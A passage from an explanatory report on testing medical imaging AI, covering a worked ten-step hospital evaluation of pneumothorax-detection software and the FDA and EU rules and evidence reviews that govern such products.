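The number of false alarms a user must dismiss for each extra finding distinguishes the failure of CAD from the later successes better than sensitivity does. These figures come from the studies above.

| Software | Alerts | Extra findings | Alerts per extra finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, optimistic estimate per 1,000 women | 2,000 to 4,000 marks | 1 cancer | 2,000 to 4,000 |
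| PRAIM's safety net | 2,233 examinations | 204 cancers | 11 |
| Aidoc, if radiologists had seen its results | About 100 scans | 55 aneurysms | 2 |

The comparison is rough because CAD could put several marks on one woman's mammograms, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers. But neither problem comes close to explaining a gap this large. A retrospective study can estimate the ratio only if it includes the many healthy patients whose scans the software will process in practice. Burhenne and colleagues' study of missed cancers could not estimate it because every woman in the study had cancer.

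Thresholds also held up when developers had set them on a population similar to the one being screened. Vara chose its thresholds using past data representative of German screening, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. An earlier retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues had tested this division of labour, in which the software handles the cases it classifies with high confidence and radiologists decide the rest. For CAD, Burhenne and colleagues measured how often 14 radiologists recalled women, but estimated the extra cancers from the software's marks, not from how radiologists used them.

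The evidence cannot show which of these features mattered most, because they appeared alongside better software and in programmes that already used two readers. The English CAD trial suggests that the second reader may have been important, since even the older software could replace a second reader.

Newer forecasts have not yet been tested in the clinic. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The study estimates that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist for a second reading could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The forecast is more credible because the data come from a real screening programme, but it relies on past readings by radiologists who had not seen the AI's score.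 A radiologist who knows that the software rated a scan low-risk may read it less carefully.

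## How to test a system before it is deployed

Early tests of CAD left out most of the healthy women whose mammograms it later marked falsely, taking up radiologists' time. It is safer to test software first on past images, then on new patients while nobody acts on the output, and only then let radiologists use it. For example, a hypothetical hospital is considering software that detects pneumothorax. Its emergency department takes 30,000 chest X-rays of adults a year, and about 1.2% of them, or 360, show a pneumothorax.

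### Step 1: Write down the use, the patients and the pass mark

The same software can replace a reader, prompt a reader or reorder a queue, and each use tolerates different errors. The hospital therefore writes down what it wants before it sees any results:

- **Use:** The software moves X-rays that it flags to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray.
- **Patients:** Adults in the emergency department.
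- **Threshold:** The manufacturer's, a score of 0.50.
- **Pass mark:** The software must flag at least 85% of pneumothoraces that have no chest drain, and no more than 8% of all X-rays, which is six or seven a day.

Without a written pass mark, a buyer or seller who wants the software to pass can point to whichever measure it did well on. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European imaging-informatics specialists, advises hospitals to involve radiologists and other clinicians in choosing the measures and estimating how common the disease is locally. It also recommends reporting PPV and similar measures alongside sensitivity and specificity.

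### Step 2: Look for results from hospitals that differ

The hospital next asks the manufacturer for results from hospitals that supplied no training images. These results are most useful when the hospitals differ in scanners, disease frequency and patients, because if the system fails at one of them, the buyer learns what to check for in its own hospital. Results from three similar teaching hospitals would add little to results from one. A pooled average can hide a failure at a single hospital, so *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 mammograms, ran its statistical tests separately for each site and each make of mammography machine.

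Grouping test results by scanner manufacturer is too coarse, because results can differ between models from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one.

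In the example, the manufacturer has good results from three outside hospitals, but none of them uses the portable X-ray machine that the emergency department is about to install.

### Step 3: Take consecutive cases, and enough of them

The hospital tests the software on its own past X-rays. It takes one X-ray from every eligible patient seen on or after a chosen date, because anyone who picks cases tends to leave out the blurred, ambiguous and dull ones that make up much of the work.

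The number of cases depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity *s* and a margin of error *w*, at 95% confidence:

diseased cases needed = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *w*²

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 139 diseased cases (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). The number of X-rays needed to find them depends on how common the disease is.

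| Share of X-rays with the disease | Consecutive X-rays needed for 139 cases |
|---|---|
| 34% (pneumonia labels at Mount Sinai) | about 400 |
| 1.2% (pneumonia labels at the NIH; pneumothorax in the example) | about 11,600 |

A test set large enough to measure overall accuracy can be too small to measure sensitivity for individual diseases. *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Model for Reading Chest X-rays*, the protocol for a study in Catalonia, calls for 600 X-rays, of which 200 show at least one of the 75 findings that the software detects. That is enough to estimate an overall accuracy of about 70% to within four points, as the researchers intended. But if each of those 200 X-rays shows one finding, there are fewer than three cases per finding on average, too few to measure the software's sensitivity for particular diseases.

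### Step 4: Build a reference standard that does not rest on the reports

A system's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the reference standard. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the system's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, and 54.1% when they also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed during 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader's sensitivity on the second count was 43.7%. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible at screening, so 54.1% understates the share of visible cancers that the system caught. The 91.3% is too high because it leaves out every cancer that the radiologists missed.

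In the example, two radiologists judge each X-ray without seeing the software's output, and a third settles disagreements. The radiologists can see later X-rays, CT scans and 30 days of medical records. At the speed of the CheXNeXt readers, reading all 11,600 X-rays would take each of the first two radiologists about 110 hours.

The hospital can save time by reading only part of the sample. The radiologists read the 1,160 X-rays with the highest software scores, plus 30 others for which the original report, a CT scan or the patient's records suggested a pneumothorax. They find 139 cases. To check what this selection missed, they also read 1,000 of the remaining 10,410 X-rays, chosen at random, and find no further cases. All this reading takes each radiologist about 21 hours.

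If the hospital finds no cases in a random sample of 1,000 X-rays, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, so as many as 31 pneumothoraces could remain among the unread X-rays. Counting them would lower the measured sensitivity considerably. The hospital accepts this uncertainty because the software and the original radiologist both missed any such case and 30 days of follow-up did not reveal it, so it probably did the patient little harm. If the software were to replace a reader, the hospital would need a larger random sample.

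### Step 5: Fix the threshold and the margin in advance

A threshold chosen to suit the test results will look better on those results than on new patients. The threshold is also the part of a system that transfers worst. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi that panels of radiologists had labelled. One network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but its sensitivity for edema at the NIH threshold fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it found only one of the 121 cases at Stanford.

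A threshold can also produce too many recalls. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the manufacturer's threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3% in a regional British programme. Local adjustment lowered the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

A hospital that wants software to replace a reader also needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it will accept. The software passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. With a margin of five percentage points on sensitivity:

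| Software minus radiologists | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | −4 to 0 | Non-inferior |
| −2 points | −9 to +5 | Inconclusive |
| −9 points | −12 to −6 | Inferior |

The non-inferiority margin needs to be justified by its effect on patients. Kelly and colleagues used five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Their first readers had a specificity of 95.2%, so they wrongly recalled 4.8% of women without cancer. The margin was generous because it would have allowed the system to wrongly recall 9.8%, about twice as many. The system's specificity was 94.3%, well within the margin.

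A non-inferiority test also needs many cases. If the software and the radiologists are equally sensitive but disagree on one diseased patient in five, a study with a five-point margin needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 630 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of passing. At a prevalence of 1.2%, that is about 52,000 X-rays, or 21 months of work at the example hospital, so several hospitals would have to pool their cases. The example hospital can do without this test because a radiologist will still read every X-ray.

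### Step 6: Report subgroups and probe for shortcuts

At a threshold of 0.50, the software flags 691 of the 11,600 X-rays (6.0%), which is within the limit. Its sensitivity depends on whether the patient already has a drain.

| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 139 | 40 | 99 |
| Flagged | 118 (85%) | 39 (98%) | 79 (80%) |

The overall figure would just pass, but the software fails on the untreated patients, who are the reason for buying it. In a small subgroup, however, software can fail a test without performing badly. Among women from the most deprived areas, Kelly and colleagues' system was seven points more sensitive than the first reader, yet it failed the non-inferiority test because the interval ran from −10 to +24 points. The interval was that wide because the subgroup had too few cancers, so the failure is not evidence of harm.

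Next come the tests for shortcuts:

1. **Rank cases by the cue alone.** For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its frequency in diseased and disease-free patients. If 29% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and 1% of the others do, drains alone give 0.64. In a test that pools several hospitals, the same check uses the hospital as the cue. A system has to beat these baselines clearly to show that it reads the lungs.
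2. **Mask the lungs.** Cover the same rectangle over the chest in every image and run the software again. An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that it can use something outside the rectangle. A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence, since a network may behave oddly on images unlike any it has seen.
3. **Match the prevalence.** Compare diseased and disease-free patients from the same hospital and the same type of machine, in equal proportions, so that neither helps to predict the disease.

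Test cases can be matched on the patient's prior risk as well as on hospital and machine. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, predicted the labels of Boston X-rays from notes on the patients' earlier hospital stays, without the images, and reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.77. They then paired each positive X-ray with a negative one from a patient whose notes suggested the same risk. On the matched pairs, an image network's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion. The network may have been inferring how ill the patients were, or X-rays of high-risk patients without the disease may be harder to read. Wang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

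Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network, are a poor substitute for these tests. They can raise suspicion about a network, but they do not reliably identify wrong answers. Gadepally, Gomella and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging*, show heatmaps of a pneumothorax network that had mistaken the tips of drainage catheters for the disease. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, for 57.5% of findings, the brightest point of the better network's heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Single points marked by radiologists fell inside it for 88.8%. The researchers also measured whether each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding that measure to the network's own confidence barely helped to detect errors at any site, and at Hanoi it made one network's error detection worse.

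### Step 7: Recalibrate, restrict or reject

Lowering the threshold can fix the example software, because it ranks cases well enough.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated pneumothoraces flagged, of 99 | 79 (80%) | 87 (88%) |
| Treated pneumothoraces flagged, of 40 | 39 | 39 |
| False alarms among 11,461 other X-rays | 573 | 756 |
| Share of all X-rays flagged | 6.0% | 7.6% |
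| PPV | 17.1% | 14.3% |

The lower threshold meets both pass marks. It finds eight more untreated pneumothoraces but raises 183 more false alarms, about 23 for each additional pneumothorax found. Because the hospital chose this threshold using these same cases, the 88% is probably a little too high and needs confirming on new patients.

Some products display a probability, which may also need correcting. If only the disease frequency differs from the data on which the developer calibrated the software, the correction is:

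local odds = displayed odds × (local disease odds / original disease odds)

Suppose that 10% of the developer's patients had the disease, compared with 1.2% locally. A displayed probability of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying this by the ratio of the local odds of disease to the developer's gives 1 × (0.0121 / 0.111) = 0.109, which is a probability of about 10%.

A hospital cannot fix software that ranks cases badly by changing its threshold. It can keep the software away from the patients or machines where it fails, ask the manufacturer to improve it, or decline to buy it. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system whose AUC fell below the required level in calibration testing. Over the next month, its developer enlarged the training data and changed the image processing, among other things. A version changed in this way is a different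 model and has to go through the tests again. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, advise hospitals to leave retraining to the manufacturer and to change thresholds only where the product and the hospital's own rules allow it.

### Step 8: Run the software silently

A silent trial runs the software on new patients without showing their doctors the output. It tests the whole chain, including file formats and network connections, without risk to patients.

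A model can fail completely at this stage. *The silent trial* describes one that predicted from images whether infants had an obstructed kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

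In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold they had set on data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the system recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ranking of cases had not deteriorated, since the AUC for single breasts was 0.98 both before and during the trial.

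The recall rate reveals a problem quickly because every woman screened contributes to it. At the first service, 1,358 women were enough to measure a recall rate of 11.3% to within 1.7 percentage points. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. The whole silent trial included 9,266 women but only 73 cancers found at screening, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about seven percentage points.

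Silent trials of software that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate have lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran an eight-month silent trial at a breast screening service in Birmingham, and 78 of the women recalled by human readers had cancer. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials. Far fewer of them reported checking the output against the patients' true condition than reported measures such as AUC. The review also found no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

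The silent period is the best time to measure what the software could add, because radiologists are still writing their reports without it. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, recommends the "enhanced detection rate". This is the number of the software's positive calls that are missing from the reports, divided by the number of reports that mention the disease. The rate is meaningful only if a radiologist has confirmed the extra calls, because otherwise every false alarm raises it. The potential gain in the Northwell aneurysm study is a ratio of this kind.

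The example hospital runs its software for three months on 7,500 X-rays.

| | Older machines | New portable machine |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Flagged | 450 (7.5%) | 300 (20%) |

On the older machines, the software flags 44 of 51 untreated pneumothoraces (86%), so it still passes. On the new portable machine, it raises far too many alarms. The hospital could choose a threshold that flags 7.5% of that machine's X-rays, which requires no labels. But staff use portable machines for sicker patients, so more of them may have a pneumothorax. The hospital therefore doesn't use the software on that machine until radiologists have checked enough of its flagged images to set a threshold properly.

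### Step 9: Test it with its users

A silent trial cannot show how radiologists respond to a system's output. One intermediate test is a reader study on local cases. According to AuntMinnie, researchers testing the RBfracture software had four clinicians at each of three hospitals read 500 cases from their own hospital with and without it. Sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points with the software, and specificity barely changed. The clinicians were reading past cases with no patient waiting, so the study did not test how they would use the software in live care.

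The next test involves real patients. Each week for six months, the example hospital decides at random whether the software is on or off. This avoids the problem in PRAIM, where radiologists could choose when to use the AI viewer. About 90 patients with a pneumothorax will arrive during the weeks with the software on, and about 90 during the weeks with it off. Roughly 64 in each group will be untreated. That is enough to detect a large change in the time from X-ray to reading, but not a change in deaths.

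The hospital needs to measure how long all untreated patients wait, including those the software misses, because moving some X-rays forward moves others back. At the lower threshold, about one untreated patient in eight would wait behind a queue of mostly false alarms, and an average over flagged patients alone would not show this harm.

### Step 10: Keep monitoring

The alert rate is the easiest measure to monitor. The example hospital expects about 44 alerts among 577 X-rays in a normal week, with a standard deviation of about six. If a fault raised the alert rate from 7.6% to 10%, a typical week would have 58 alerts, which is within three standard deviations and could be chance. Over four weeks, the total would be about 231, more than three standard deviations above the expected 175. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week and warn that these make drift hard to detect.

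Accuracy can change while the alert rate stays steady, and checking accuracy requires labels. Awais and Rehman consider it unrealistic to check every case. They suggest sampling cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, as well as known misses and alerts with serious consequences. This sample is useful for finding faults but cannot be used to estimate sensitivity, because it leaves out the cases that both missed. Adding a small random sample would help. The hospital should also repeat the local test after any change to the software, a scanner or an imaging protocol.

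Two kinds of automation could reduce the work:

- *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) combines several signs of change in the incoming data into one number, and after an initial reference period it needs no labels. An earlier version followed model performance closely when researchers introduced changes artificially. Real changes may be subtler.
- *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) uses a group of language models to extract the answers from radiologists' final reports. This is much cheaper than a panel, but once radiologists can see the software's output, their reports are no longer an independent check on it.

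*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Cheaper ways to test

The simplest way to reduce the number of X-rays needed is to enrich the sample with diseased cases. The example hospital could search its records for 139 pneumothoraces and add 300 normal X-rays. Sensitivity and specificity remain usable if the chosen cases are typical, though a search of old reports finds only the cases radiologists noticed. The PPV has to be recalculated using the local prevalence. At 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would be about 89% in the enriched sample and 17% in the emergency department.

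The recalculated figure is still imprecise. With 300 normal X-rays, the specificity could be anywhere from about 92.5% to 97.5%, so the local PPV could be from 12% to 29%. For a rare disease, most of the uncertainty about false alarms comes from having too few normal cases, which are the easiest to collect.

A small hospital with 3,000 X-rays a year would see about 36 pneumothoraces, so collecting 139 would take nearly four years. If the software found 32 of the 36, its sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 75% to 96%. Awais and Rehman propose that hospitals without data specialists should, at a minimum, test the software on a representative local set of X-rays from their main scanners, then track alerts, disagreements and equipment changes. This would catch a gross failure, such as a threshold that flags half the patients, but would miss a five-point drop in sensitivity.

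Sharing test sets spreads the cost of labelling. A shared set can rank products fairly but is a poor guide for setting a local threshold, because the threshold at which a system matched human readers changed greatly even between two sets of PERFORMS cases.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) adapts public scans to local conditions. Soliman altered 21 public chest CT scans to imitate lower radiation doses and thicker slices, then ran a freely available nodule detector on each version. Sensitivity was 45.2% on the original scans, 41% to 42% at the lower doses and 26.2% with slices 5 millimetres thick. A hospital that uses thick slices could learn from this test, at almost no cost, that the detector might miss more nodules on its scans. The absolute figures are less useful because the test used only 21 scans and the detector's training collection, LUNA16, was drawn from the same public source.

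Some researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy without local labels. If the model's probabilities are right, they imply its accuracy. Suppose four X-rays have disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The expected number of diseased patients is 2.0, with 1.7 expected among the two positive calls, so the estimated sensitivity is 85%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the probabilities separately for each class, using labelled data from the original hospital, and average several such estimates. They tested the method on two sets of everyday photographs, mostly with artificial distortions, and on skin images from seven outside sources.

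| Measure | Average error of the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 |
| AUC | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 |
| PPV | 24.1 |

With an error of 16 points in sensitivity, the example hospital cannot tell whether its software detects 80% or 88% of untreated pneumothoraces. The method also assumes that the link between confidence and correctness still holds at a new hospital, which unlabelled images cannot confirm. Li and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample when the hospitals differ greatly.

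Choosing between products is an easier problem. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six models for detecting pneumonia in Spanish X-rays without using the Spanish labels. When they first trained a small classifier on top of each model, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that one neighbouring pair of the six had swapped places. The new method helped most when there were few labelled images from another hospital. When there were many, ranking the models by their accuracy on those images worked as well or better. The study covers one disease and one destination, and the method can tell a hospital which model is probably best but not whether that model is good enough.

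## What regulators and professional bodies require

A manufacturer needs a regulator's permission to sell imaging software, but that permission does not mean that most of the testing described above has been done. In the US and the EU, regulators mainly review tests that the manufacturer ran before the sale. They do not test the software at the hospital that buys it, and they seldom ask for a trial that measures what happens to patients.

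### Clearance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging AI falls into class II, the middle one. The manufacturer files a premarket notification, or 510(k). According to a 2025 Federal Register notice, the manufacturer may not sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. Software with no suitable predecessor can take the "de novo" route if its risk is low or moderate (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

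The 510(k) route compares a product with an earlier product. A manufacturer can get clearance without showing that its software reads images as well as a radiologist, so clearance does not confirm a radiologist-level claim. Because each new product only has to match an earlier one, small shortfalls could add up over several generations.

The FDA adds testing requirements, called special controls, that depend on what the software does.

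| Type of software | What it does | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas | Readers do better with it |
| Diagnosis | Scores a finding that the user has marked | Readers do better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks areas and scores them | Readers detect and diagnose better with it |
| Triage | Flags urgent cases for early reading | It triages effectively |

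The FDA regulated detection software as class III until 2020. Its definition of detection software, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, excludes software meant to replace a radiologist's review.

Manufacturers usually run two kinds of test. In a standalone test, they run the software by itself on labelled images and report measures such as sensitivity and specificity. In a reader test, radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. The special controls also require enough test cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each.

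The reader test is more useful than the radiologist-level studies because it measures how well the people who will use the software perform with it. A standalone test would not have shown that the AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment failed to help the radiologists. But the readers usually work on past cases selected to include more disease than usual, so a manufacturer can pass without learning how many false alarms the software raises in an ordinary week.

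The same rules apply to newer kinds of model. In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray detection software, built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

### Updates and performance in use

The FDA assesses a device as it is at one point in time, and a manufacturer that changes it later may have to file again. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers agree on updates with it in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", and Congress made this law in 2022. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release any update that stays within the plan without a new submission. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI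 Radiology Tools*, an order that took effect on 17 June 2026 put machine-learning software in class II if it takes measurements from images and has such a plan.

If the only pass mark in a plan for updating a model is an overall AUROC on one reused test set, a retrained version could pick up a new shortcut and still pass. A careful plan would set pass marks for subgroups, such as pneumothorax patients without a drain, and reserve fresh images for each update.

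The FDA has not settled what it will ask of manufacturers over a product's whole life. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that they explain how they kept test data independent of training data and report results by subgroup. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final.

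In September 2025 the FDA opened a consultation on measuring the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a response when performance falls, and how users' behaviour affects the results. These are the right questions, because a model's decision threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks cases well. But the consultation imposed no requirements, and clearance still rests mostly on evidence gathered before a device is sold.

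The rules for generative software, which writes text rather than scoring a fixed list of findings, are less settled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such software in August 2026 and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency has given "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status gives a company more contact with reviewers during development but does not permit it to sell the product.

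### The attempt to exempt radiology software

The law lets the FDA drop the 510(k) requirement for a class II device if review is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, the company behind the Harrison.Rad models, petitioned for a partial exemption covering all four types of software in the table. The exemption would have let a manufacturer with one earlier clearance of a related type sell further products without review, if it monitored them after sale, made the instructions for use available inside the software and supplied only sites that trained their users. If the FDA had not responded within 180 days, the petition would have counted as granted.

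The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, describes its reasons:

- **Clearance is about a product.** It does not show that the manufacturer is good at developing the next one, which may need different data, a different reference standard and different clinical knowledge.
- **Users cannot always see errors.** The petition argued that radiologists would notice any harmful change in the software. The FDA replied that on a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.
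- **Nobody would check the monitoring plans.** Manufacturers would have judged their own risks, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each plan.

The FDA also reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every submission on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. This is the best evidence in the dispute that experience does not guarantee good testing. It doesn't show that harmful products would have reached patients, since some holds may have concerned poor documentation of a sound test. On the other hand, the review left out products that never won clearance.

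### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer also has to write a clinical evaluation showing that the output is accurate and relevant to the condition in the intended patients, and keep collecting evidence after the software goes on sale. Previously collected data can be enough for the evaluation. Many older products entered the market under looser rules, which often let manufacturers certify their own software. A 2023 amendment gives qualifying products until the end of 2028 to comply with the regulation.

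The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Three of these duties bear directly on testing:

- **Data.** Training, tuning and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life.
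- **Disclosure.** The instructions for use must state the accuracy that testing found and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of patients.

The AI Act's requirement for representative data goes further than a held-out test, because a random sample of one hospital's images may not represent the hospitals that will buy the product. But the law does not define "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate" in numbers, and it leaves much of that detail to technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

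Partly for that reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to keep medical devices in the high-risk regime. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, objected that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. The association wants manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the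 device rules alone.

Whether medical devices will stay under the AI Act is still undecided, because the Commission's reform of the device rules is a separate bill. As health ministers met on 30 September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the German testing bodies' association, warned against using that reform to take devices out of the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members have a commercial interest in assessments, and manufacturers have one in avoiding them.

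### How much evidence marketed products have

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, and those for 93 did not report testing at more than one site. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger set of 903 devices, about three quarters of them in radiology, and suggests that the gaps persist.

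| Finding | Devices |
|---|---|
| Summary reports a clinical performance study | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| Summary states that there was no such study | 218 of 903 (24%) |
| Study was prospective | 41 of 505 (8%) |
| Study was randomised | 12 of 505 (2%) |
| Study gave results by sex | 145 of 505 (29%) |
| Study gave results by age group | 117 of 505 (23%) |

These counts describe only what the FDA publishes. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* notes that the agency omits most of what applicants submit. A manufacturer may have run a subgroup analysis that does not appear in any summary, but an unpublished analysis is little help to a hospital choosing a product.

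Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 products on the European market. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and found such evidence for about two thirds of 173 products. That is progress, but a product counts as having evidence if it has a single accuracy study, which may be internal and may come from the vendor.

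### What the reporting checklists make authors disclose

Researchers have also written checklists of what a paper should contain. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging generally. STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small studies of a system in live care.

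| Checklist | Test data | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Where the data came from, how the authors divided them and whether any patient is in more than one part; whether there was an external test | How the authors defined it and why, who labelled the images, their qualifications and how much they disagreed |
| STARD-AI | Whether cases were consecutive, random or convenient; how the authors collected and prepared the data; whether they fixed thresholds in advance | Why they chose it, and whether the people who set it had seen the model's output |
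| TRIPOD+AI | How the development and test data differ in setting, eligibility and outcome; results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | How the authors defined the outcome and, if it took judgement, who judged it |
| DECIDE-AI | Which patients and users took part, and how the system fitted into their work | Less emphasis; authors report errors, harms and how often users followed the advice |

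These items cover many of the weaknesses in the radiologist-level papers. STARD-AI would have required the second version of the CheXNet preprint to state that its developers had not fixed the thresholds beforehand. CLAIM would have required the first version to state whether they had divided the images by patient.

Reporting checklists such as CLAIM expose a study's weaknesses but do not forbid them. A study can satisfy CLAIM with an internal test on report-derived labels, as long as the paper describes the test. Enforcement is up to journals, and neither the FDA nor the EU requires the checklists for permission to sell a product.

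### Local testing and shared registries

Professional societies' recommendations come closest to what the evidence supports. The joint statement by five radiology societies advises buyers to evaluate a product on their own data before using it and to monitor it afterwards. The American College of Radiology runs ARCH-AI, which recognizes practices that meet standards for choosing, testing and overseeing AI. In a letter to the FDA on the exemption petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) said it had drafted a practice parameter on AI for its council to consider that spring, as a basis for accrediting practices the way it accredits imaging equipment.

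The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares a product's performance at one site with national benchmarks. A small hospital sees about 36 pneumothoraces a year, too few to reveal a moderate fall in sensitivity quickly. A registry that pooled cases from 20 such hospitals would have 720 a year, enough to reveal one within months. It could also show that a product fails on one make of scanner. Like a single hospital's monitoring, a registry is less reliable if its reference standard comes from radiologists' final reports.

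The college suggested that, if the FDA granted the petition, it should allow exempted products only at sites that had committed to join such a registry. The FDA refused the petition, so this condition does not apply.

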